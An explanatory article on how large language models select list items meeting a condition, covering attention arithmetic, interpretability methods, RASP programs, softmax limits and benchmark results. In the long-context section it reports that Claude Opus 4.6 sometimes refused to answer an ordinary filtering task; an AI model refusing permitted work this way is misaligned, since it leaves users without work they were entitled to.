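# How large language models pick out the items in a list that meet a condition

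## The task and the parts of the network involved

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. People often give a model a list and ask for the items that meet a condition, such as the vegetarian dishes on a menu or the unpaid invoices in a table. The model learns a procedure for this during training; engineers don't program it in. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability (the study of the computations inside neural networks) therefore have to measure and experiment on the network to find out what the procedure is.

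The prompts in this research are simple. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) uses one whose first line is "Options: Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen". The second line asks the model to find the fruit among these options, and the third is "Answer:". The correct next word is "Peach".

The task has an exact definition, which comes from functional programming, a style of programming in which functions can take other functions as inputs. The operation "filter" takes a list C and a condition ψ, where ψ gives true or false for any item, and it returns the items that pass:

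filter(C, ψ) = {c in C for which ψ(c) is true}

In the example, C is the five objects and ψ(c) is "c is a fruit", so the result is {Peach}. The research papers call ψ the predicate. With "is a vehicle" as the condition, the same list gives {Bus, Scooter}. In the final step, the model performs an operation on the result that depends on the wording of the question. For the vehicles, the right answer is "Bus" if the user wants the first one, "Two" if the user wants a count, and "Yes" if the user only wants to know whether there are any.

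Sen Sharma and colleagues divide the task into three stages. First the model works out what each item is, since the word "Peach" reaches the network as a code number that doesn't indicate a fruit. Then it selects the items that meet the condition. Finally, it carries out the last step and produces the answer. Programmers would call these stages map, filter and reduce. This division describes the task, and only experiments can show whether the network carries out the stages in separate places and in this order.

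### Tokens, layers and attention

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many common words are a single token, but one version of the Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token becomes a vector, a long row of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Llama-70B, the model used in most of the list experiments, has 80 layers.

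Each layer adds something to the vector. The running total at a given token is the residual stream, and its value at any one layer is an example of an activation, the general word for the numbers a network computes along the way. For layer ℓ:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + m(ℓ) + the sum of a(ℓ, j) over all heads j

Here h is the residual stream, m(ℓ) is the output of a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and a(ℓ, j) is the output of attention head j in that layer. Because the parts are added together, information from an early layer can persist until a much later one uses it. Researchers can also treat the final vector as a sum and examine what each part contributed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this property as central to the field. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each token into a score for every token in its vocabulary.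 For the fruit prompt, the relevant prediction is the one at the last token, the colon after "Answer".

By the last layer, the residual stream at the colon has to favour "Peach". That word appears roughly twenty tokens earlier, and only the attention heads move information between tokens, since an MLP works on one token at a time.

Under a rule called the causal mask, a token can receive information only from itself and earlier tokens. In the fruit prompt the list comes before the question, so the activations at "Peach" are the same whether the prompt goes on to ask for a fruit or a vehicle. The model therefore can't mark "Peach" as the answer at that token, and has to do the matching at the question or after it. If the question comes before the list, the model could in principle check each item as it goes along. The difference between these two layouts, called question-last and question-first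 prompts, matters for nearly every result about list selection.

An attention head works with three vectors, each of which it computes from the residual stream with its own learned matrix. The query, at the token that is to receive information, determines which other tokens will score highly. Every token that could supply information has a key, which the head compares with the query, and a value, which is what the head copies if the comparison goes well. The weights on the tokens are

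softmax(qKᵀ/√d)

where q is the query, K is the stack of keys for all tokens up to and including the current one, and d is the number of entries in the query. The product qKᵀ gives one score per token: multiply the query and the key entry by entry, then add up. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing simply because the vectors are long. Softmax then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are all positive and add up to 1. Finally the head averages the values using these weights, passes the result through one more matrix, and adds it to the residual stream at the receiving token.

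### Selecting the peach in two dimensions

A toy example shows how this arithmetic can select items from a list. Suppose a head's keys have only two entries, the first for "fruit" and the second for "vehicle". Peach has the key (1, 0), bus and scooter have (0, 1), and phone and pen, which are neither, have (0, 0). Suppose also that, after division by √d, the query at the colon is (4, 0) when the question is about fruit and (0, 4) when it is about vehicles.

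| Item | Key (fruit, vehicle) | Weight with query (4, 0) | Weight with query (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | (0, 1) | 1.7% | 48.7% |
| Peach | (1, 0) | 93.2% | 0.9% |
| Scooter | (0, 1) | 1.7% | 48.7% |
| Phone | (0, 0) | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Pen | (0, 0) | 1.7% | 0.9% |

With the fruit query, peach scores 4 and everything else scores 0. Since e⁴ is about 54.6 and e⁰ is 1, peach gets 54.6 out of 58.6, or 93%, of the attention, so the head copies mostly peach's value to the colon. With the vehicle query, the bus and the scooter get about 49% each, so the colon receives a blend of their values. This blend summarizes what matched reasonably well, but another part of the network has to turn it into "Bus" or "Two".

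The query's length matters as well as its direction. A query of (1, 0) also points at fruit but would put only about 40% of the weight on peach.

The same five keys serve both questions, and only the query changes. This works with the causal mask because the model can compute the keys while it processes the list, before it reaches the question, and the condition comes in later through the query. A real head has far more dimensions, none of them labelled, and must also handle commas, line breaks and the words of the question. Still, Sen Sharma and colleagues argue that a small group of heads, which they call filter heads, selects items in essentially this way.

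### Patching, ablation and probes

Most of the evidence for claims like that one comes from three kinds of experiment. Two interfere with the network, and the third only reads from it.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with a source prompt, which supplies the activation, and a destination prompt, which receives it. The source prompt is about where the Eiffel Tower is, and the model completes it with "Paris". The destination prompt is about the Colosseum, and the model completes it with "Rome". The researcher runs the source prompt and saves its activations, runs the destination prompt to see the normal answer, and then runs the destination prompt again with one activation replaced by its saved counterpart. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried enough information to change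 the answer.

Patching can reveal only the parts of a model that behave differently in the two prompts. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note that replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre reveals the parts that deal with the landmark, while replacing the English sentence with an Italian one reveals the parts that deal with the language.

Patching an activation from a correct run into an incorrect one tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the right answer. Patching an activation from an incorrect run into a correct one tests whether the activation it replaces was necessary. The two tests can give different results because, when an answer depends on two components working together, repairing only one doesn't restore the answer, but breaking either one ruins it. Both kinds of result hold only for the kinds of prompt that the researchers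 tried.

Ablation means disabling a component and checking what the model can no longer do. A researcher may set the component's output to zero, replace it with its average over many texts, or block an attention head from attending to certain tokens. If accuracy collapses, either the model was relying on the component or the ablation pushed the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. A good control is to disable the same number of randomly chosen components and compare the drop in accuracy.

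A small drop in accuracy is harder to interpret because some models have backup heads, which do little until another head fails and then take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite one study in which the backups restored about 70% of the lost effect, so an important head can look less important than it is when researchers remove it alone.

A probe is a simple classifier, separate from the model, that researchers train to read some property from the model's activations. It learns from many labelled activations to distinguish "fruit" from "not fruit", and high accuracy on new examples indicates that the activations contain that information. To check that the probe hasn't just memorised its training examples, researchers can train a second probe on random labels and see how much worse it does.

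A probe's accuracy, however high, does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) treats this as a main limitation of the method. For example, a probe for fruit would probably succeed at the token "Peach" even in a prompt that asks for the vehicles in a list, where being a fruit does not make an item the answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions can then confirm or reject.

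### How the model fills in what an item is

The toy example assumed that the key for "Peach" already contained "fruit". Evidence for that first stage comes mostly from research on factual recall, meaning how a model completes a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle".

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of patching on GPT-2 XL, an early model with 1.5 billion parameters. They ran each sentence normally, then with random noise added to the vectors for the subject ("Space Needle"), and then with the same noise but one activation restored to its value from the normal run. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation at the last token of the subject, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect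 at this token came from the MLPs, whose contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

The last token of a name is a sensible place for this because the causal mask makes it the only token of the name that can draw on all the others. For example, "Clint" could refer to many people until "Eastwood" follows it.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied what information builds up at the last subject token. They converted the activation there into vocabulary scores, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share of related words rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Cancelling the output of the early MLPs reduced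 that share by about 88%, while cancelling attention reduced it by less than 30%. So the model attaches many associations to the subject, most of which it won't need to complete the sentence.

Geva and colleagues also traced how the model extracts the right association from the bundle. When they blocked attention from the last token of the sentence to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by as much as 60%. The last token first receives information from the rest of the sentence, which states the relation, and then attention retrieves the matching fact from the subject. Selecting from a list is similar, except that there are several items to choose between. Information may already have crossed between the two tokens in a layer before the blocked one, so they blocked several neighbouring layers at once.

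*Too Late to Recall* (2025) found the same two active regions, early layers at the subject and middle-to-late layers at the last token, in every language model it tested. But Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, reject the common idea that each fact is stored in a particular MLP layer. They searched for small sets of layers that were enough to retrieve a fact at the subject's tokens and in which every layer was needed. Most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and in about 80% of cases a different set of layers also worked. It is unclear whether the model ever uses these alternative sets in normal operation.

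In the same experiments, the subject's tokens needed no further processing after, on average, layer 4.61 of 32 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and layer 7.97 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. The meaning of a list item is therefore usually in place before most of the layers have run.

These findings concern single subjects in sentences, and lists might work differently. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested lists directly in Llama-70B, using prompts that put the question after the list. For every item, they replaced the activations in all layers with those the same word had produced in a neutral text that stated no condition. The model still answered 96.06% of 512 prompts correctly. In these prompts, then, the model represents what a peach is with almost no help from the surrounding words, and it can use the same representation for whatever question follows.

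## What attention can select in theory

Once an item's activations contain what the item is, the model still has to compare that with the condition. The programming language RASP makes it easier to see which comparisons attention can carry out. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, and each of its operations matches something that a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, can do.

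A RASP program works on sequences that have one entry per token. Some operations change each entry separately, as an MLP does. To move information between tokens, a program uses two operations together:

- select(keys, queries, condition) compares every key with every query and produces a table of trues and falses, with one row for each query.
- aggregate(table, values) goes through the table row by row and averages the values in the columns that are true. A row of true, true, false over the values 10, 20 and 30 gives 15.

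Select does the work of the query-key comparison in an attention head, and aggregate does the work of the weighted average. The fruit task then takes five lines:

```
kind    = category(tokens)
asked   = tokens in ["fruit", "vehicle"]
wanted  = aggregate(select(asked, True, ==), tokens)
matches = select(kind, wanted, ==)
answer  = aggregate(matches, tokens)
```

Here "category" stands for a lookup table that maps "Peach" to "fruit", "Bus" and "Scooter" to "vehicle", and every other token, including the words of the question, to "none". The next two lines find the word in the question that names the category and copy it to the other tokens. The fourth line compares that word with each item's kind. At the colon after "Answer", the row for the five items is false, true, false, false, false, so the last line returns "Peach". The second aggregate depends on the first, so a transformer needs at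 least two layers of attention to run this program.

RASP's selection is all or nothing. Softmax gives every token some weight, and the difference matters more as lists get longer.

### The limit that softmax sets

Suppose that k of the n items match, that every non-match has the score m, and that every match scores δ more. Softmax gives each match a weight of e^(m+δ) divided by the total, k·e^(m+δ) + (n − k)·e^m. The factor e^m cancels, and the k matches together receive

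share = k·e^δ / (k·e^δ + n − k)

For a single match, this works out as follows.

| Items | Share with a gap of 5 | Share with a gap of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 96.7% | 99.98% |
| 100 | 60.0% | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 12.9% | 95.7% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 68.8% |

In a real prompt, n includes every token the head can attend to, commas and question words among them.

Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, rearrange the formula to find the gap a head needs. For a head to keep a share c of its attention on the matches, δ must be at least ln[(n − k)/k · c/(1 − c)]. For one match to hold 90% of the attention, the gap must be 3.8 with 6 items, 9.1 with 1,000 and 16.0 with a million. Each tenfold increase in the number of items adds about 2.3 to the required gap.

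A head could keep its attention focused as the prompt gets longer if its scores could grow without limit, but *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that they can't. A model has a finite vocabulary, so its starting vectors lie within a bounded region. MLPs are continuous functions and attention takes weighted averages, and neither can turn a bounded region into an unbounded one. In any one trained network, the scores therefore stay within a fixed range however long the prompt is. If that range has width δ, no token in a prompt of n tokens can receive more than e^δ/n of the attention, and this ceiling falls towards zero as n grows.

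Some heads reach this limit sooner than others. When the researchers ran about 4,000 tokens of code through Gemma 2B, a small Google model, the gap between the highest and lowest score averaged 5.69 across its heads. With that gap, a single token can receive at most about 7% of the attention. The widest gap was 14.78, which would allow a single token to receive more than 99%.

Veličković and colleagues also trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 81.3% with 256 and 12.4% with 16,384.

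Attention can still pick out a match that gets only a small share of the weight. Suppose one item in 1,000 matches, with a gap of 5, and all the values have the same length and point in unrelated directions. The 999 wrong values then mostly cancel, and their weighted sum is about 3% as long as a single value, while the match contributes 13%. Items in a real list have some content in common, though, which doesn't cancel.

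Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- **Scaling the scores with length.** *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) builds the number of tokens into the softmax, by multiplying the scores by s·ln(n), where s is a learned number. This turns e^δ into n^(sδ), so the share of a single match rises towards 100% whenever sδ is greater than 1. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025), a study of how networks represent token positions, found that the change improved performance on longer texts with almost every method of representing position it tried.
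- **Adjusting the sharpness.** Veličković and colleagues divide the scores by a number that depends on how spread out the attention is. On the task of finding the largest item, this raised accuracy at 1,024 items only from 53.8% to 57.7%, and they describe it as an ad hoc fix.
- **Replacing softmax.** Vasylenko and colleagues use a function called entmax, which gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. In the version they tested, one match takes all the attention once the gap reaches 2, whatever the length of the list. They trained small models to look up values in 64-token sequences and tested them on sequences about 1,000 times longer. Softmax models got 3.0% right, models with scaled softmax 26.7%, and models with an entmax that adapts to length 95.3%. On sorting, every method failed at eight times the training length.

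The Llama and Gemma models in the list experiments use softmax, but the prompts are only a few dozen tokens long. At 40 tokens, a single match that scores 5 higher than every other token still gets 79% of the attention.

### Combining conditions

RASP can join two selections with "and" or "or", one cell of the table at a time. An attention head has only scores, and comparing a key with the sum of two queries gives the sum of the two separate scores. In the toy example with keys for fruit and vehicle, adding the queries (4, 0) and (0, 4) gives (4, 4). The bus, the peach and the scooter then all score 4 and get 33% of the attention each, while the phone and the pen get less than 1% each. The summed query therefore selects items that are fruit or vehicles. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that summing queries from a real model worked this way in about 65% of trials.

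This "or" fails when an item meets both conditions. Suppose the two key entries stand for "red" and "fruit", and the list is cherry, banana, ruby and pen. With the query (4, 4), the cherry scores 8, the banana and the ruby 4, and the pen 0. The cherry gets 96% of the attention, as if the query meant "red and a fruit". But if the cherry is removed, the banana and the ruby get nearly 50% each, although neither is a red fruit. The sum selects whichever items meet the most conditions.

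To reliably select items that are both red and fruit, an MLP could compute max(0, red + fruit − 1) at each item, which is 1 only when both properties are present, and the key could include the result. If the question comes after the list, the model has to compute this before it processes the question, so it would have to prepare for every pair of properties that the question might combine, and 100 properties form 4,950 pairs. Alternatively, separate heads could apply the two conditions, and a later layer could keep only the items that both heads selected.

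In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) calculated how accurately four heads in GPT-2 detect repeated words when all four must respond for a word to count as repeated. This rule produced one false alarm in 600 test words and missed no repeats. Two of the heads were already very accurate alone. Balogh also combined the responses outside the model, so the result doesn't show that GPT-2 combines them itself.

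Selecting the items that are not fruit requires another entry in the key, for "is an item in the list". Among the five items alone, the query (−4, 0) gives the peach less than 1% of the attention and each of the others about 25%. But commas, line breaks and the words of the question aren't fruit either, so each would get as much attention as the bus. If the query also has +4 on the new entry, items that aren't fruit score 4, while the peach and the commas score 0.

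### Counts and empty results

When an attention head averages the values of matching items, it loses the number of matches. If k items match equally well, each gets a weight of about 1/k, and the head returns the mean of their values. For example, if the head selects fruits and one entry of every fruit's value vector is 1, the mean of that entry is 1 whether the list has one fruit or four.

Weiss and colleagues recover the count using a neutral token at the start of the text. The head always selects this token along with the matches. The token has a value of 1, and all the others have 0. With k matches, the average of the selected values is 1/(k + 1), and an MLP can compute k from this average. For the bus and the scooter, the average is 1/3, so k is 3 − 1 = 2.

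The method gets harder to use as the count rises, because the averages get closer together. One match gives an average of 0.50 and two give 0.33, but nine give 0.100 and ten give 0.091, which a network with slightly uneven attention could easily confuse. Real models may not go wrong this way, since Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, found counting errors that differ from model to model and don't fit a simple account of diluted attention.

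When no item meets the condition, a head still has to attend to something, because softmax weights always add up to 1. If the user asks for an animal in the list of bus, peach, scooter, phone and pen, all five items score 0 and get 20% of the weight each, so the colon receives a blend of five irrelevant values. Softmax has no equivalent of the default value that RASP's aggregate returns when a row has no trues.

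The start token can act as a default that receives most of the attention when no item matches. Suppose that matches score 10, non-matches 0 and the start token always 5. With five items and no match, the start token gets 97% of the attention and can pass on a value that means "none". With one match, it gets less than 1%. A start token can also help with the "and" query. If it scores 6, it gets more attention than the banana or the ruby, which each meet one condition and score 4, but less than the cherry, which meets both and scores 8. Weiss and colleagues cite earlier work on BERT, an older language model, which found that many heads sometimes attend mostly to separator tokens, possibly as a way of doing nothing.

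### Why the order of the prompt matters

The original RASP has no causal mask, so any token can select any other. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) uses RASP-L, a version that adds the mask. The mask determines whether an item can carry a match flag, a signal in the item's own activations that it meets the condition.

The proof goes layer by layer. Before the first layer, the vector at position i depends only on i and the token there. Suppose that at some layer, the vector at every position depends only on the tokens up to that position. In the next layer, the heads at position i read only from position i and earlier ones, and the MLP reads only from position i. The new vector therefore also depends only on tokens up to i, and the same holds for every later layer.

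A match flag on "Peach" has to be true when the condition is "is a fruit" and false when it is "is a vehicle". If the condition comes after the list, nothing computed at "Peach" depends on it, so neither training nor more layers can put the flag there.

If the condition comes first, the model can compute the flag at the item itself. In the RASP program, the last two lines change to:

```
flag   = (kind == wanted)
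answer = aggregate(select(flag, True, ==), tokens)
```

An attention head copies "fruit" from the question to each item, an MLP compares it with the item's kind and flags matches, and a head at the colon collects the flagged items. The query at the colon is the same for every condition because it only has to match flags. If the question comes last, these lines fail because the causal mask prevents "Peach" from attending to it. At "Peach", "wanted" then has nothing to select and returns its default value.

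When the question comes first, a model can use flags but doesn't have to. The original program, which does the matching at the colon, works with either order, and a model could use both methods at once. Experiments are needed to show which it uses.

### Hand-built programs and trained networks

A RASP program shows that a transformer with suitable weights could do a task. *Tracr* (2023) compiles such programs into transformers. Neither shows that training would produce the same solution.

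Weiss and colleagues checked this on eight small tasks, such as reversing a sequence or counting how often each token occurs. For each task, they trained transformers with the number of layers and heads that their program needed. On seven of the eight tasks, the best network got more than 99.5% of its outputs right. The attention patterns closely matched the program for one version of the counting task. For reversal, the second-layer head matched the program, but the first-layer head seemed to have learned another way to measure the length of the sequence.

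Trained networks differed more from the program on sorting. The program needs two layers, but networks with a single layer averaged 99.0% accuracy. They appeared to exploit having only 100 possible symbols by counting each symbol and working out the order from the totals. When the researchers also rewarded networks for copying the program's attention patterns on three of the harder tasks, the networks learned those patterns and got at least 99% right, so they were able to run the programs even where ordinary training might lead to a different method.

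Ordinary training on text can also produce heads that select by a condition. Weiss and colleagues' counting program starts by selecting every token identical to the current one, and Balogh found three heads in the smallest GPT-2 that behave much like this. A network with the same design but random weights had none. Two of the heads rarely responded to new words, even when the text contained 180 different words, while the third responded wrongly to 63% of new words when the text contained only five different words. Training fixed the condition in the weights of all three heads, whereas in a filter task the condition changes with every prompt and the head has to take it from the question.

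## Test prompts and how well models do on them

To study how a model selects items internally, researchers need many prompts of the same form that the model can usually answer. Sen Sharma and colleagues built theirs around six tasks. Each task requires the model to find the items that meet a condition, but the final step differs between tasks.

| Task | List | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
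| Select one | Elephant, maple, toilet, camera, juicer, mall | Which is a bathroom item? | Toilet |
| Select one by letter | a. Banana, b. Paperclip, c. Oven, d. Dress, e. Church, f. Bench | Which is clothing? | d |
| Select first | Church, scarf, pendant, slow cooker, temple | What is the first building? | Church |
| Select last | Horse, anklet, golf ball, cow, necklace | What is the last animal? | Cow |
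| Count | Trombone, flute, guitar, train, car | How many vehicles are there? | Two |
| Check existence | Refrigerator, museum, notebook, toaster, juicer | Is there a kitchen appliance? | Yes |

The researchers also tested the select-one task with conditions other than type of object. They asked which person in a list is an actor (Clint Eastwood, listed with Neymar and Hillary Clinton), which person is from China (Jet Li), which landmark is in Peru (the Plaza de Armas in Cusco) and which word rhymes with "glue" (blue). Rhyme differs from the other conditions because it depends on how a word sounds, which a model trained on text has to learn indirectly.

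Other versions of the prompts keep the condition but change the presentation. The items appear on one line or as bullet points, the question comes before or after them, and the prompt is in English, Spanish, French, Hindi or Thai. These versions let the researchers check whether a mechanism they find in one kind of prompt also operates in the others.

### Accuracy on short lists

Sen Sharma and colleagues tested four models on 1,024 prompts for each task, each with the question after the list. Llama-70B refers to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

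| Task | Llama-70B | Gemma-27B | Gemma-9B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select one | 99.3% | 99.0% | 98.9% | 98.4% |
| Select one by letter | 98.6% | 97.8% | 97.9% | 98.0% |
| Select first | 78.4% | 75.3% | 68.6% | 50.9% |
| Select last | 87.0% | 89.0% | 78.0% | 68.7% |
| Count | 67.4% | 64.2% | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| Check existence | 91.0% | 96.3% | 95.9% | 94.6% |

All four models are nearly perfect when a single item matches, but they do worse when they have to choose between matches. In the examples of select first and select last above, two items match, so a model that found both and picked one at random would be right half the time. Llama-8B's 50.9% on select first is close to that, although accuracy alone can't confirm that it picks at random.

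Every model was better at finding the last match than the first. This is surprising given the results of *The Position Curse* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models could find items by position, with no condition to meet. In lists of 20 items, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, found the right item 83.9% of the time when the position was counted from the start, but only 16.1% of the time when it was counted from the end. Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model from early 2026, picked the wrong letter 27% of the time when asked for the second-to-last of four. Finding the last animal in a list doesn't require counting backwards, which may be why models don't have this problem on the select-last task.

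Counting the matches is the hardest of the six tasks for every model except Llama-8B, and size helps little. Llama-70B beats Llama-8B by 28 points on select first but by only 4 on counting. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B always gave the right length for lists of up to 20 items when it had to count every item, so counting itself probably isn't the difficulty. However, their prompts included three worked examples, which Sen Sharma and colleagues' prompts lack.

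Changing the type of condition made less difference. On select one, Llama-70B got 98.4% right for professions, 99.2% for nationalities and 100% for landmarks. The lowest score for any of the four models was Gemma-27B's 91.6% on nationalities. Sen Sharma and colleagues give no accuracies for rhymes.

The position of the question made almost no difference to accuracy on select one. Llama-70B got 99.32% right whether the question came first or last. Llama-8B's accuracy changed the most, from 99.51% to 98.44%, a difference of 11 prompts out of 1,024.

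### Controls for the experiments inside the model

A language model produces one token at a time, and Sen Sharma and colleagues judge its answer by the first token. The right output is "Clint" for Clint Eastwood and "Uk" for "ukulele", which the model splits into several tokens. They make sure that no two items in a list begin with the same token, because if the list included another Clint, they couldn't tell from "Clint" which man the model had selected. Scoring only one token also rules out some natural requests, such as asking for every match.

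For the experiments on activations, the researchers typically use 512 prompts that the model already answers correctly. If they included failures, they would often be studying something other than selection. For example, a model might pick the wrong person because it doesn't know where Ken Watanabe is from, and changing the part of the network that carries the condition wouldn't fix that.

This control removes fewer than 1% of Llama-70B's prompts on select one, but about a third on counting. The counting results therefore describe only the cases in which the model succeeded, which may be the easier lists.

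### The same operation on different kinds of item

A model's accuracy on familiar categories such as fruit and vehicles may not carry over to other lists. Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026) tested this in *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* with a counting task that required no filtering. They gave models lists of addresses, chemicals, cities, people's names, phone numbers or symbols, separated by vertical bars, and asked how many items each list contained. No item appeared twice in a list. The shortest lists had 7 to 17 items and the longest had 550 to 650, with 20 lists for each length range and type of item.

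The gap between a model's accuracy on its best and worst types of item was 41 percentage points for OpenAI's o3, 24 for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6 for Kimi K2. The paper's headline figure of over 40% therefore applies only to o3. With so few lists, a gap as small as Kimi K2's could be due to chance. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

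Several simple explanations failed to account for the gap in accuracy between types of list. A chemical name takes 41 tokens on average and a city about 3, but when the researchers gave every type of list the same number of tokens, every model still had a gap of more than 25 points. Naming the separator in the prompt or putting tags around each item hardly changed the gaps for o3 and Claude. Giving o3 more time to reason tended to widen its gap, with little effect on its accuracy. When models could run Python code to count the items, they became more accurate overall, but the gap grew.

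It is less clear that meaning is the cause. To test this, the researchers shuffled the tokens within each item, which destroys the meaning but keeps the tokens. Accuracy changed substantially, as expected if meaning matters. But shuffling also makes it harder to see where one item ends and the next begins. When the prompt named the separator, the models did about as well on shuffled lists as on normal ones. The researchers interpret this as a sign that models respond more to patterns of tokens, such as the many digits and brackets in chemical names, than to meaning.

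Training also affects these differences in ways that are hard to predict. Ríos-García and colleagues compared versions of one 13-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained further on 60,000 examples unrelated to counting. Training on one dataset of conversations raised accuracy at counting phone numbers from 20% to 30% but lowered accuracy on addresses from 16% to 9%. It changed the model's score on a standard school mathematics test by about one point.

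### Long inputs

The prompts for the six tasks are a few dozen tokens long, while some current models accept a million. The best-known test of long inputs is the needle in a haystack, in which a model must find one sentence (the needle) in a long irrelevant text. Strong models now do this almost perfectly. The test resembles the select-one task, but the needle is often easier to find because it shares words with the question.

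Searches are harder when several items match or the condition requires some logic. *Long-context Language Models Fail in Basic Retrieval Tasks Without Sufficient Reasoning Steps* (2024) gives the example of a list of five people: Jack is 30, Mike 20, Lee 50, William 20 and James 35. If a user asks for the ages of Jack, Lee and James, the model can do three separate searches. The question of who is 20 has two matches, and the question of who is over 32 requires the model to compare numbers. The only way to break either of these questions into smaller searches is to check each person in turn.

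The strongest models of 2026 do well on some tests of this kind. In OpenAI's eight-needle test, a long conversation contains eight identical requests, and the model must reproduce the reply to a specified one, such as the third. The programmer Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on those of up to a million.

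GraphWalks, another OpenAI test, gives the model a long list of links between the nodes of a network. One task is a filter task with several matches, in which the model has to name all the parents of a node, meaning the nodes that link to it. According to the website Agentpedia, Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, had an F1 score of 97.5 out of 100 on this task with a million tokens. F1 penalises both missed matches and false ones. Mythos 5 did worse on breadth-first search, where the model follows links outwards from a starting node and the matches from each round determine what to look for in the next. It scored 91.1 with 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with a million.

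### Near misses and large numbers of items

These high scores don't mean that models can reliably filter any long list. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) tested models on lists of random letter strings, with each list about 128,000 tokens long. The models had to find five neighbouring strings that met a series of conditions, such as starting with or containing certain letters.

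| Request | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one matching run | 95% | 87% | 93% |
| Find all matching runs | 93% | 99% | 59% |
| Find all, with near misses in the list | 5% | 7% | 1% |

Each list contains only one matching run, so the first two requests have the same answer, but the second requires the model to rule out everything else. Claude scored lower on the first request only because it sometimes refused to answer. For the third request, the researchers altered a quarter of the strings so that each met one of the conditions. Meeting one condition therefore no longer singles a string out, and the model has to check combinations of conditions at thousands of places.

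The most common cause of these failures was running out of output tokens, which were limited to 16,000. On a related task, finding five neighbouring strings in alphabetical order, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 62% to 92% when Jain and Velingker raised the limit to 128,000. But even with the higher limit, accuracy fell to 10% when they shortened the strings so that a text with the same number of tokens held about 60,000 strings instead of 26,000. The number of items to check therefore affects accuracy separately from the length of the text.

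All three models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5, so the table doesn't show what the best models of late 2026 can do.

### Classifying many items and adding them up

Many practical requests combine selection with a total, such as counting the customers who complained last month. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests this with collections of short texts that are easy to classify, for example as positive or negative. Each text has a user ID and a date. The model must answer questions about the whole collection, such as which label is most common or how the labels changed after a certain date.

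The question comes at the end, so the causal mask lets the researchers ask 25 different questions about the same collection without processing it again each time.

Most models scored below 50% with 128,000 tokens. To find out why, the researchers wrote the correct label next to each text, so the model no longer had to classify anything. This raised the scores of four models by 0.8 to 10.9 points. Most of the difficulty therefore lay in finding the relevant texts and combining them, rather than in classifying them.

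Some models also scored badly because they left questions unanswered. With 256,000 tokens, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions and got 44.5% of those right. GPT-5.2, released later in 2025, got 52.8% of its attempts right but attempted only 32% of the questions. Out of all the questions, GPT-5 got about 37% right and GPT-5.2 about 17%.

### Matching by meaning

The NoLiMa test, short for "No Literal Matching", removes the words shared by the question and the needle, which ordinarily make the needle easy to find. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

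Small models do poorly at this even in fairly short texts. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B answered 36.7% of NoLiMa questions correctly when the text was 4,000 tokens long and 17.2% when it was 32,000. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. On a more conventional question-answering test, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell only from 86.4% to 77.0% over the same range.

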